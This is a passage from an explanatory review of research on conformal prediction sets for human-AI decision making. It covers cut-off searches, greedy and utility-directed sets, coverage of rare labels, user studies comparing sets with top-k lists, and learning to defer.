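
- With the lower one, people are right 80% of the time, wrong 10% of the time with the true label in the set, and wrong 10% of the time because it is missing.
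- With the higher one, people are right 82% of the time, and the true label is missing only 2% of the time.

The higher cut-off is better, but the search tries the lower one first. In 12% of cases, the result implies that the higher one would fail too, either because the person missed the correct label when it was in the set (10%) or because both sets lack it (2%). In the other 88%, the search tries the higher cut-off on a new photograph, where people are right only 82% of the time, instead of counting a likely success on the original one. The recorded accuracy of the higher cut-off is therefore 0.88 × 0.82 = 72%. More data would not correct this, and the search would eventually discard the better cut-off.

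The size of the error will vary from task to task, but it biases the search against cut-offs that produce longer sets. A designer can guard against this by using the search only to make a shortlist, then testing those cut-offs on new cases and counting only the answers people actually gave.

### The test on crowd workers' answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested the search by replaying it on the answers that crowd workers gave to the noisy photographs under strict enforcement. For each of the 1,080 photographs outside the calibration set, the search picked a cut-off and received an answer that a worker had given when shown the resulting set. They also checked all 120 cut-offs to find the best one for these data, which let them calculate regret.

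They compared six algorithms over 30 runs each. Half were versions of successive elimination. The other half were versions of UCB1, a bandit algorithm that always tries the cut-off with the highest average plus margin, so it favours cut-offs that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Each came in three versions:

- The ordinary version used only the result for the cut-off it tried.
- The "assumption-free" version added inferences that don't depend on counterfactual monotonicity. It recorded a failure for any cut-off whose set lacked the true label, and the same answer for any cut-off that gave an identical set.
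- The full counterfactual version also used counterfactual monotonicity.

The two full versions had clearly lower regret than the other four, and counterfactual UCB1 had the lowest. It has no proven bound, because no one can predict how many cut-offs each answer will settle. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take the good results as a sign that counterfactual monotonicity may roughly hold for this task. The results are only weak evidence of this, since a search can find a good cut-off even if some of its inferences are wrong.

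Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also compared the cut-offs that the searches found with the one chosen by the 2023 method. People were more accurate with the cut-off from counterfactual UCB1 and, on average, with the cut-offs that counterfactual successive elimination had not discarded. The researchers describe the advantage as significant. This suggests that the multinomial logit model does not describe crowd workers well enough to pick the best cut-off for them. But the 2024 searches used information that the 2023 method lacks about how people answer when they have a prediction set. The searches were also evaluated on the same answers they learned from, which could make their cut-offs look slightly better than they are.

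Collecting this information can be cheap when the experts are crowd workers. The whole experiment cost £7,150 for 194,407 answers, less than four pence each. At that rate, a live search with 1,080 answers would cost about £40. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that a study on this scale would be expensive with specialists such as doctors, though a single search needs far fewer answers.

### Breaking the monotonicity assumption on purpose

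The search might fail badly if extra options often helped people. To test this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez altered the recorded answers for a chosen share of the photographs. Among the answers to sets that contained the true label, they randomly shuffled which ones counted as right. A photograph might then have a right answer with ten options and a wrong one with three. This breaks interventional monotonicity, and counterfactual monotonicity with it.

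The searches did gradually worse as more photographs were shuffled. When all of them were shuffled, people's accuracy with the cut-off from counterfactual UCB1 was 3.8% lower than with the best cut-off.

That loss is modest, but it could be enough to prevent complementarity. If the best cut-off gave 87.4% accuracy, as in the invented example at the start, a relative loss of 3.8% would leave about 84.1%, just below the classifier's 84.8%.

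The test is also fairly mild, because shuffling makes the number of options irrelevant on average but doesn't make longer lists better. If extra options regularly reminded experts of something important, the search would err in a consistent direction, and the loss could be larger.

### What the search needs in practice

Most importantly, the true label has to become known after each answer, because it is needed to check whether the expert was right and which sets contained the right label. This is easy with photographs from a labelled collection. In medicine, the true diagnosis may take months to emerge, or emerge only for patients who have a further test. If doctors order that test mainly for patients who look seriously ill, the search will use data from an unrepresentative group and may produce a poor cut-off for everyone else.

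The 2023 method also needs true labels for the calibration set, the estimation set and the confusion matrix, but these can all come from old records. The 2024 search could run during a trial period with known answers and then stop. Regret would then matter less than the chance of ending with the best cut-off, which is the focus of *best-arm identification*. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez leave a guarantee of this kind for future work.

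They also assume that the cases and the experts' answers are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and that the recorded true labels are correct. The first condition would fail if the experts improved with practice, because their early results would no longer describe them, or if a new scanner produced different images. In either case, the designer would have to repeat the search.

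*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a later search method that doesn't use counterfactual monotonicity. The paper's system limits which actions people can take over a series of steps, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much it limits them. The search for the best setting relies on a *Lipschitz* condition, which means that a small change in the setting can change people's expected results only by a limited amount. A poor result at one setting is then evidence against nearby settings, so the search can discard whole intervals at once. Slivkins notes that under such a condition, a result at one setting provides little information about distant ones. The designer also has to supply the limit on how fast results can change. If that limit is too low, the search may discard the interval that contains the best setting.

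## Can sets be built for the expert's accuracy instead of for coverage?

The searches for the best cut-off compare only conformal sets. A designer can use them to choose how many labels an expert sees, but can't drop a label that the expert tends to confuse with the true one while keeping a lower-ranked label. A set can therefore have the right coverage without being the set that makes the expert most accurate. De Toni and colleagues asked whether other sets would make experts more accurate, and found simple cases in which they would.

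### A better set without the likeliest answer

One example reuses the three labels from the case in which accuracy dipped and recovered, but with an expert who is slightly better at recognising label 1. The classifier knows the probabilities exactly, and the unaided expert answers as follows:

| True label | Probability | Answers 1 | Answers 2 | Answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
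| 2 | 0.35 | 40% | 60% | never |
| 3 | 0.25 | 40% | never | 60% |

The expert guesses blindly when label 1 is true. If removing a label leaves the odds between the others unchanged, accuracy with each set is:

| Set | Accuracy when 1 is true | Accuracy when 2 is true | Accuracy when 3 is true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| {1, 2} | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
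| {1, 2, 3} | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three of these sets, and the best of those three is the full list, which gives the expert no help. With {2, 3}, accuracy rises to 0.60 because the expert never confuses labels 2 and 3 with each other. Coverage falls from 100% to 60%, so a designer who required high coverage would reject the better set.

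The best set, {2, 3}, leaves out label 1, the classifier's most probable answer. In 100 cases like this one, label 1 is true in 40. An expert with the full list gets about 13 of those 40 right, and 36 of the other 60. With {2, 3}, the expert gets all 40 wrong and the other 60 right. If the labels were diseases, a doctor using this set would misdiagnose every such patient who had disease 1, even though it is the most likely diagnosis. Average accuracy improves by 11 cases in 100, but the average doesn't show that all the errors fall on one group of patients.

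The gain also depends on how poorly the expert recognises label 1. If they recognised it more than 60% of the time, the full list would be better than {2, 3}.

### Why the best set is hard to find

A computer can find the best set by checking every one when there are 16 labels, which allow 65,535 non-empty sets, but 50 labels allow more than a thousand trillion. De Toni and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, so a method that always solves it quickly is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

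One member of that family is the clique problem, which is to determine whether a group of people includes k who are all friends with one another. The proof turns this into a question about prediction sets by making each person a label, with all labels equally likely. When one person's label is true, the imaginary expert spreads their answers evenly over that label and the labels of everyone who is not that person's friend, so the expert never confuses the labels of two friends.

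Suppose four labels are equally likely, and the expert confuses D with A and B but can tell every other pair apart. With all four labels, the expert is right half the time when A or B is true, always when C is true, and a third of the time when D is true, which averages 58%. With only {A, B, C}, the expert is right whenever the true label is in the set, which is 75% of the time.

In general, k mutual friends among n people give a set with accuracy k/n. Conversely, if a set reaches accuracy k/n, repeatedly dropping the label with the most non-friends in the set never lowers accuracy and leaves at least k mutual friends. A fast way to find the best set would therefore give a fast way to find the largest group of mutual friends.

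Finding a nearly optimal set is also hard. Other researchers had already shown that finding a group even roughly as large as the largest one is hard, and the same translation extends that result to prediction sets. With L labels, no fast method can guarantee accuracy within a factor much smaller than L of the best possible, unless the whole family of problems turns out to be easy. Offering only the top label already achieves a factor of L, since that label has a probability of at least 1/L. With sixteen labels, that guarantees only a sixteenth of the best possible accuracy.

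These results concern the worst case, and the experts in the proofs have very odd patterns of confusion. De Toni and colleagues suspect the problem is easier for some kinds of expert, because a simple method almost always found the best set in their simulations.

### The greedy algorithm

That method is a *greedy algorithm*, which builds a set one label at a time and always adds the label that helps most at that step. It needs the expert's confusion matrix and classifier scores that are reliable as probabilities. From these it estimates the expert's accuracy with any set:

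**estimated accuracy = the sum, over the labels in the set, of the classifier's score × the predicted chance that the expert picks that label when it is true**

The predicted chance comes from the multinomial logit model, the choice model that Straitouri and colleagues used to tune their cut-off. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Rank the labels by the classifier's score.
2. Run one round with only the top label allowed, another with the top two, and so on up to the full list.
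3. In each round, start with an empty set and keep adding whichever allowed label gives the highest estimated accuracy, until no allowed labels are left.
4. Return the set with the highest estimated accuracy seen at any point.

Suppose the classifier scores a photograph 0.54 for "dog", 0.26 for "cat" and 0.20 for "truck". Experts mistake dogs for cats 40% of the time, and cats for dogs equally often, but they never confuse either with a truck. Estimated accuracy is 0.54 with only "dog" in the set. Adding "cat" would lower it to 0.48, while adding "truck" raises it to 0.74. Adding "cat" as well would lower it to 0.68, so the algorithm returns {dog, truck}. Conformal prediction can't produce this set, because the classifier scores "cat" above "truck". In effect, the system decides between dog and cat, which the classifier does better than the expert, and leaves the expert to decide between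 dog and truck.

The algorithm is guaranteed to find a set whose estimated accuracy is at least as high as that of any conformal set based on the same ranking. Each round ends with all the allowed labels in the set, so the algorithm tries every such conformal set, and it keeps the best set it has tried. The guarantee covers only estimated accuracy, so real accuracy could be lower if the model of the expert is inaccurate. The algorithm does not guarantee coverage.

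In every round, the greedy algorithm first chooses the classifier's top label, because the expert's accuracy with a one-label set equals that label's probability. Greedy sets therefore always let the expert choose the AI's most probable diagnosis. But in the example with three numbered labels, the algorithm tries {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} and never {2, 3}, so it misses the largest gain. It returns the full list and does no better than conformal prediction.

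### Results with simulated experts

De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on the noisy photographs that the crowd workers had labelled, using experts simulated from people's unaided answers. In each of ten random splits, they used 800 photographs to calibrate the system and 400 to test it. They compared greedy sets with four kinds of conformal set, and the table shows the best of the four at each noise level.

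| Noise level | Simulated expert alone | Classifier alone | With the best conformal sets | With greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 95 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| 110 | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.603 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

Checking every possible set did no better than the greedy algorithm. At noise level 110, conformal sets raised accuracy by almost 15 points. Greedy sets added another 0.6, about as much as the results varied between splits. The advantage of greedy sets was larger at level 125, where the simulated expert made more mistakes.

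The gaps were wider in artificial tasks with weak experts. For these tasks, De Toni and colleagues simulated experts by training a second model on data in which noise partly or wholly replaced one useful feature. The table shows results for the weakest of these experts.

| Number of labels | Classifier alone (approximate) | Weakest expert alone | With the best conformal sets | With greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
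| 10 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.525 | 0.567 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.452 | 0.896 | 0.936 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.296 | 0.569 | 0.665 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.463 | 0.907 | 0.946 |

On the task with ten labels and the 90% accurate classifier, an expert using conformal sets was no more accurate than the classifier alone, while an expert using greedy sets was more accurate than either the classifier or the expert alone. For the strongest simulated expert on this task, accuracy with greedy sets was less than one percentage point higher than with the best conformal sets (0.953 against 0.944).

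Greedy sets have the advantage because they less often contain both the true label and the wrong label that the expert most often chooses instead. In one of the ten-label tasks, De Toni and colleagues found both labels together two to three times less often in greedy sets than in conformal sets, even though the greedy sets were larger overall.

Coverage doesn't explain the difference. At noise level 110, greedy sets and the most accurate conformal sets both had 96.2% coverage. In the artificial task with the weakest classifier and the strongest expert, the basic conformal sets had 63.7% coverage and the greedy sets only 50.2%, yet the expert was more accurate with the greedy sets (36.4% against 34.0%).

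All of these experts were simulated, and the researchers gave the greedy algorithm the exact choice model that produced the experts' answers. When De Toni and colleagues compared the model with crowd workers' answers under strict enforcement, the model tended to overestimate the workers' accuracy, although its estimates followed the same trend as α changed. Conformal prediction also had an advantage, because the researchers reported its results for whichever α did best on the test photographs.

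The check against real answers used only conformal sets, so it can't show how people would choose from a set like {dog, truck}. The confusion matrix also averages over photographs and people. The algorithm can remove "cat" even when anyone would recognise the cat in the photograph, because people often confuse cats and dogs in other photographs. An expert who is unusually good at recognising cats would lose the option as well.

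No one appears to have tested greedy sets on people. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses confusion matrices to decide which of several experts to ask, and each chosen expert then picks from an ordinary conformal set, but this is also a simulation. The closest test with people is by Giacchetta and colleagues. Their model estimates how often people make mistakes on each true label, with and without support, and uses the estimates to decide which cases should come with support. In two tasks, people did at least as well under this policy as when they chose for themselves when to see the support. This is evidence for taking people's specific mistakes into account, but the model didn't choose the labels in the sets.

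### Coverage, accuracy and what the person needs

Hullman and colleagues describe a "murky relationship" between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals. They compare prediction sets with reliable probabilities. A doctor who knows the probability of each disease, and how bad each kind of mistake would be, can work out which action is best on average. A prediction set doesn't include those probabilities, so there is no single best way to use it.

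Coverage also ignores what the person already knows. Someone who fully understood how the photographs relate to the labels would learn nothing from a set, whatever its coverage. A doctor may know things the classifier doesn't, for example from talking to the patient, and coverage may be much lower among patients who mention a particular symptom.

The greedy algorithm aims for accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor deciding between melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and psoriasis. Even if psoriasis is more likely, the doctor may be right to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma loses valuable time. A system that only counts right answers might remove "melanoma" from the set because this helps the doctor correctly name conditions that are more common.

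They suggest that designers reverse the usual priorities by first requiring a set to be useful to the person and then seeking as much coverage as possible. They also warn against trying many coverage levels and keeping whichever works best, since the result may not carry over to a slightly different task or group of experts. Instead, they want researchers to test explicit models of how people use sets.

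Strict enforcement addresses part of this criticism. The person knows how to use the set, because they must choose from it, and designers adjust coverage to maximize accuracy. Hullman and colleagues cite the method of Straitouri and colleagues as an example of asking which coverage leads to the best decisions. But the concern Hullman and colleagues raise about private information is more serious under strict enforcement, because a doctor can't act on such information if the set omits the correct diagnosis.

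### Sets for a stated cost

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also finds a gap between progress in conformal methods and their practical impact, and suggests the gap persists because predictions are almost never the end goal. Several recent methods start from the loss a decision causes.

*Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the designer assign a penalty to each possible set, then looks for sets with low penalties that keep the chosen coverage. In the simplest version, each label has its own penalty, such as the discomfort of the test needed to check for that disease. The method adds these penalties to the running total of classifier scores that determines when a set is full. A more flexible version can give a low penalty to sets of related diseases.

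They applied the method to photographs of skin diseases. For one patient with squamous cell carcinoma, a standard conformal set contained nine diagnoses, some benign and some malignant. Their set contained five, all from one family of malignant diseases, which makes the next step clearer. In their experiments, the method often cut the stated cost substantially, in some cases by 60–75%.

This is almost the opposite of what the greedy algorithm does. Doctors often confuse related diseases, so a doctor who had to name the exact disease might do badly with a set of five related options. The same set would work well for a doctor who only needed to decide whether to order a biopsy. The sets in this study were suggestions to clinicians, and the study measured the cost of the sets, not how well clinicians did with them.

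Other methods calculate the action directly from the set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider a cautious user who wants a result at least as good as some promised level, with probability 1 − α. They prove that if this user knows only the set and its coverage, the best rule is to take the action whose worst outcome among the labels in the set is least bad. They also show that well-designed sets contain all the information this user needs. These sets need not come from a cut-off on a score, and they need not be nested, so a label can leave the set as α falls.

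The rule ignores everything outside the set. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that this is dangerous if a rare outcome is disastrous. They minimise the average loss in the worst case that the coverage allows. When the worst loss outside the set is greater than the worst loss inside it, an action's score is:

**worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside the set)**

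Suppose a set contains eczema and psoriasis but not melanoma, and α is 0.05. Prescribing only a cream has a loss of at most 3 if the patient has one of the two listed diseases, but 1,000 if the patient has melanoma. Adding a biopsy raises the maximum loss for the listed diseases to 6 and lowers the loss for melanoma to 20. The rule of Kiyani and colleagues selects the cream alone, because 3 is less than 6. The formula gives the cream alone a score of about 53 and the cream with a biopsy a score of 6.7, so it recommends adding the biopsy. The theory behind the formula assumes that the coverage holds for each kind of case, which is usually impossible to guarantee. However, Wang and Dobriban report fewer critical mistakes in tests with ordinary coverage.

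This formula protects the patient from a disease that the set omits. An expert under strict enforcement must name one of the listed diseases, so they have no comparable protection unless they can order a biopsy regardless of which disease they name.

Researchers have extended these methods in several directions:

- *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) applies the same kind of formula to cases that arrive one after another, and adjusts the size of the sets along the way.
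- *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) seeks a guarantee for each action separately.
- Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, deal with actions that change the outcome, such as sending a customer a marketing email. They build one set for each action and require coverage for the action that the rule selects.

In all of this work, from Kiyani and colleagues onwards, a formula chooses the action. No person has to pick a label from the set, so the work provides no evidence about how accurate such a person would be.

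### Rare labels

Average coverage can hide very poor coverage of rare labels. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* studies this with photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. Conformal sets with a target coverage of 90% contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species the sets included the right answer at most half the time. If required to choose from these sets, even a perfect botanist would misidentify at least half the photographs of each of those 421 species.

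A separate cut-off for each species fixes the coverage but produces sets of 780 species on average. The paper proposes a compromise that divides the classifier's score for each species by that species' share of the photographs. If daisies make up 10% of photographs and a daisy scores 0.60, its new score is 6. An orchid that makes up 0.1% and scores 0.05 gets a new score of 50, so it enters the set first. With this change, the sets contained 2.57 species on average, and the number of poorly covered species fell to 180. These counts are rough because more than two-thirds of the species had fewer than ten test photographs.

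The designer can also give extra weight to chosen labels. In the paper, giving extra weight to the 33 species at risk of extinction improved their coverage but made the sets slightly larger. In medicine, the same approach could keep a rare but dangerous disease in the set.

This work assumes that people always choose from the set, but it simulates them as verifiers, random guessers or mixtures of the two. The new score raised the simulated people's accuracy for the species they identified worst and slightly lowered it for those they identified best. Unlike real botanists, they didn't confuse particular species with each other, so the simulation can't show whether the extra rare species in the sets would mislead people.

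### Starting from the person's own shortlist

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) first ask the person for a shortlist. The AI then removes some labels and adds others, using one cut-off for labels the person listed and another for labels they left out. The designer sets a maximum for how often the AI removes the true label when the person listed it, and a minimum for how often it adds the true label when the person missed it. In tests on images, medical texts and numerical predictions, the joint sets could have higher coverage than the person's or the AI's own sets, or be smaller, or both.

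Because the shortlist is specific to each case, this method does not rely on average mistakes as the greedy algorithm does. A person who clearly sees a cat can list "cat", and the first limit makes the AI unlikely to remove it if it is correct. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the method to several rounds, in which the AI's sets can influence what the person proposes next. The result is still a set, though, and Noorani and colleagues did not measure how accurately people would choose a final answer from it.

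## Do sets help more than one recommendation, a fixed-length list or a division of cases?

A designer can use a classifier's scores without building conformal sets. The system can recommend only the top label or show a *top-k list* of the k highest-scoring labels, where k is the same for every case. It can also divide the cases, so that the AI answers some alone and a person answers the rest.

In most experiments that compare these designs with prediction sets, people could choose any label. The experiments therefore test whether showing people a set helps, and give only indirect evidence about requiring them to choose from it.

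### Sets against lists of three

Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with top-3 lists in a preregistered trial, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited 450 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of three tasks and to either no help, top-3 lists or conformal sets, with 50 people in each of the nine groups. Neither display showed the classifier's scores or ranking.

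The tasks required no special training:

- In ObjectNet, people identified everyday objects in 100 photographs taken from awkward angles. Each photograph stayed on screen for 0.22 seconds.
- In GoEmotions, they judged the main emotion in 50 Reddit comments.
- In Few-NERD, they sorted 50 names from Wikipedia sentences into categories such as athlete, company and body of water.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top-3 lists missed the true label in the calibration data, then used that miss rate as α for the conformal sets.

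| Task | Classifier alone | True label in top-3 list | True label in set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (20 labels) | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| GoEmotions (10 labels) | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Few-NERD (20 labels) | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On the test cases, the lists contained the true label slightly more often than the sets did, but people were more accurate with the sets on all three tasks. The next table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

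| Comparison of accuracy | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 list over no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
| Set over no help | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Set over top-3 list | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p < 0.001) |

On GoEmotions, the gap between sets and lists was 3.7 percentage points (59.1% against 55.4%). People with sets were also clearly faster than people with lists on Few-NERD (d = 0.9), but the difference in speed on the other two tasks could easily be due to chance. Lists did not make people significantly faster or slower than no help on any task.

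The sets were shorter on average than the lists, and their length showed how unsure the classifier was. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. A follow-up with another 100 people suggests that singletons matter a great deal. It replaced the ObjectNet classifier with one that was right only 61.1% of the time. People with sets gained much more from the better classifier than people with lists did. A better classifier produces more singletons, while a top-3 list always leaves three options, however sure the classifier is.

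People chose from the lists slightly more often than from the sets (97% against 95% on ObjectNet, for example). Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length of the sets helps people tell when to trust them. A simpler possible explanation is that a longer display is more likely to include the label a person already had in mind.

### Did people with sets beat the classifier?

Prediction sets can help people more than a top-3 list does without achieving complementarity. On ObjectNet, all three groups were more accurate than the classifier, including the people without help, so the people with sets achieved complementarity. On GoEmotions and Few-NERD, the classifier alone was more accurate than all three groups.

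Strictly requiring people to answer from the set would probably not have changed the result on GoEmotions. People with sets were right 59.1% of the time and chose a label outside the set about 8% of the time. Even if enforcement had made every outside answer right and left the other answers unchanged, their accuracy would have risen only to about 67%, which matches the classifier's 67.2%. Most of their errors were wrong choices within the set, which enforcement would not prevent.

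The task itself may be part of the problem. For the comment "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", the set contained admiration, approval and optimism, and only optimism counted as correct. A classifier trained on the same collection can learn how its annotators tended to label such comments, but a newcomer has little chance to learn this from 70 cases, including practice.

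The averages also don't show that people with sets tended to do worse on some objects than people without help. This happened with bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, which the classifier was poor at recognising. A designer who knew this in advance might leave such cases entirely to people.

### Sets against one guess and ten guesses

The trial had no group that saw only the top label, so it doesn't show whether a set is better than a single recommendation. Zhang and colleagues included such a group in their preregistered experiment, which divided 600 participants equally among four conditions: no help, the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, and a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Participants saw the classifier's scores with the single labels and the lists of ten, but not with the sets.

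Each person labelled 16 photographs and could search all 1,000 labels, not just the suggested ones. Four of the photographs were originals and twelve were corrupted. Half were easy for the classifier and half were hard.

Across all photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with one guess, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. The classifier's top label would have been right about 58% of the time on this mixture, so all three displays led to complementarity. But the displays ranked differently by accuracy depending on the kind of photograph. In the table, the figure in brackets is the share of photographs for which the display contained the true label.

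| Photographs | Average set size | Accuracy with one guess | Accuracy with ten guesses | Accuracy with a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

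Sets did no better than the other displays on easy photographs, whether original or corrupted. On the easy corrupted ones, the top label was always right, so extra labels could only distract. On the hard originals with shorter sets, showing the set was clearly better than showing one guess and probably better than showing ten, though there were only ten such photographs.

On hard corrupted photographs, people did better with sets than with either alternative, but they did no better with sets of about 91 labels than without help. Much of the advantage arose because the sets contained the true label far more often. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee how often this happens for corrupted photographs, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The sets happened to contain the true label for 90% of the photographs the researchers selected, but for closer to 80% in other samples.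 In practice, the advantage of sets would probably be somewhat smaller.

### How often people looked elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues counted the people who never chose a label outside their display.

| Display | Always chose from it on the 4 originals | Always chose from it on the 12 corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 39% | 3% |
| Ten guesses | 95% | 25% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 48% |

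About half of the people given sets therefore chose an answer outside their set at least once on the corrupted photographs. These are shares of people, so the share of answers from outside the sets could be much lower.

Choosing a label outside the display was not the main source of error on the originals. When people answered wrongly, the correct label was in the display about 60% of the time with sets and 80% with lists of ten. In some of these cases, people may have chosen a label outside the display, which strict enforcement would have prevented, but in others they picked the wrong label from it.

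A wrong suggestion can also help someone who is free to look further. People could click on a suggested label to explore a tree of related ones, and 60% of those shown one guess appeared to use the tree to find a better match. Someone who sees that "minivan" is nearly right might find the correct vehicle nearby in the tree. Restricting people to the suggested labels would remove this benefit, which is probably larger with 1,000 labels than with sixteen.

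### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

The two experiments compared sets with very different lists. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, the sets were shorter on average than the lists of three, and the lists didn't show how certain the classifier was, so only people with sets could judge this. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, some sets were nine times as long as the lists of ten, and the lists came with scores that people could use to judge how much to trust each label.

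The choice of cases matters too. The trial drew its cases at random from the test data and reported one average per task, so gains on harder cases would hide any losses on easy ones. The experiment with corrupted photographs deliberately separated easy cases from hard ones.

The results agree where the conditions are most similar. On the hard originals with sets of about eight labels, the sets were shorter than the lists but contained the true label almost as often, and people did better with them. A set seems to help more than a fixed-length list when it has fewer labels and is about as likely to contain the right one. If the top label is almost certainly right, a single recommendation is better still, and a well-built set should then contain only that label.

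### Does the coverage guarantee help people?

A later experiment separated the effect of the coverage guarantee from that of the varying length of the sets. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, 2024) recruited 600 people through Prolific, again with 50 in each group and again free to choose any label. The participants judged people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some saw conformal sets with a target coverage of 90%. Others saw sets from a method that also applies a cut-off to the classifier's scores, but chooses the cut-off to reach a given average length, with no coverage guarantee.

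On the voice recordings, conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for female speakers and 36% for male speakers, compared with no help. Sets without a coverage guarantee raised them by 32% and 30%. Neither method was consistently better on the other tasks. The two kinds of set had similar coverage in practice, so people had no obvious reason to benefit from the guarantee itself. The guarantee matters to the designer, who needs to know how often the sets will leave out the right answer.

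Another version equalised coverage by using a separate cut-off for each group of people in the data. This made the benefits less equal. In the occupation photographs, the classifier was less accurate on older people, so the sets for their photographs had to be longer to reach the same coverage. The odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people, although the fall could be due to chance. The paper recommends equalising the length of the sets instead of their coverage.

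That advice may not apply when people must choose from the set. With ordinary conformal sets, coverage in the photograph task differed by up to 11 percentage points between age groups, and people restricted to the set can't choose a correct label that it omits.

### Hand-picked photographs

Babbar and colleagues compared sets with a single recommendation in a small experiment where people with sets were free to answer outside them. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but people with sets rated the help as more useful (6.9 against 5.4 out of 10) and reported more trust in the model (8.0 against 5.9).

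The choice of photographs should have favoured sets, because the researchers deliberately picked six of the 18 so that the top label was wrong but the set contained the true one. Cresswell and colleagues object that the experiment can't count as a randomised controlled trial because of this hand-picking. The selection makes the lack of any gain in accuracy more striking, but Zhang and colleagues note that 15 people per group is too few to detect a difference reliably.

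The higher ratings may not mean much either. When Zhang and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep their display for another 16 photographs, the average was $1.78 for sets, $1.70 for one guess and $1.84 for ten guesses. All three averages were more than the display had added to people's earnings.

### Two suggestions on harder questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and let them give a different answer. The questions ranged from long reading passages to graduate-level science and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small language model that newer ones have since outperformed. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific took part in the study as a whole.

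On 122 questions from the part of the test where the AI was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two suggestions. The AI alone was right 37.7% of the time. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions that the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, so the list of two worked much like a single recommendation for them.

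### How learning to defer works

*Learning to defer* trains a system to decide which cases the AI answers alone and which go to a person. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) stress in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the AI should learn to make up for the person's weaknesses rather than just minimize its average error. If a person will answer certain cases anyway, making the AI more accurate on those cases doesn't help.

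Suppose a system has to label 500 noisy photographs and 500 sketches, and the AI is better with photographs while the person is better with sketches. The table uses invented figures.

| Who answers | Right on 500 photographs | Right on 500 sketches | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 475 | 300 | 77.5% |
| Person alone | 400 | 425 | 82.5% |
| AI answers photographs, person answers sketches | 475 | 425 | 90.0% |
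| Strict sets with one label for photographs and three for sketches | 475 | 437 | 91.2% |

Dividing the cases beats both the AI alone and the person alone because each answers the cases they are better at. Real cases rarely fall into such obvious kinds, so the system has to learn which ones to hand over to the person.

Babbar and colleagues use a method that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020. It adds "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and needs training cases that include both the true label and the person's answer. Training raises the score of the true label in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" when the person was right. On a new case, the system hands the case to the person if "defer" scores higher than every real label. The designer can change how often this happens by adjusting the weight of "defer" in training.

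A simpler rule is to hand the person every case in which the AI's confidence is below some limit. This needs less data, but some of those cases may be even harder for the person than for the AI.

### A division of cases is a special kind of set system

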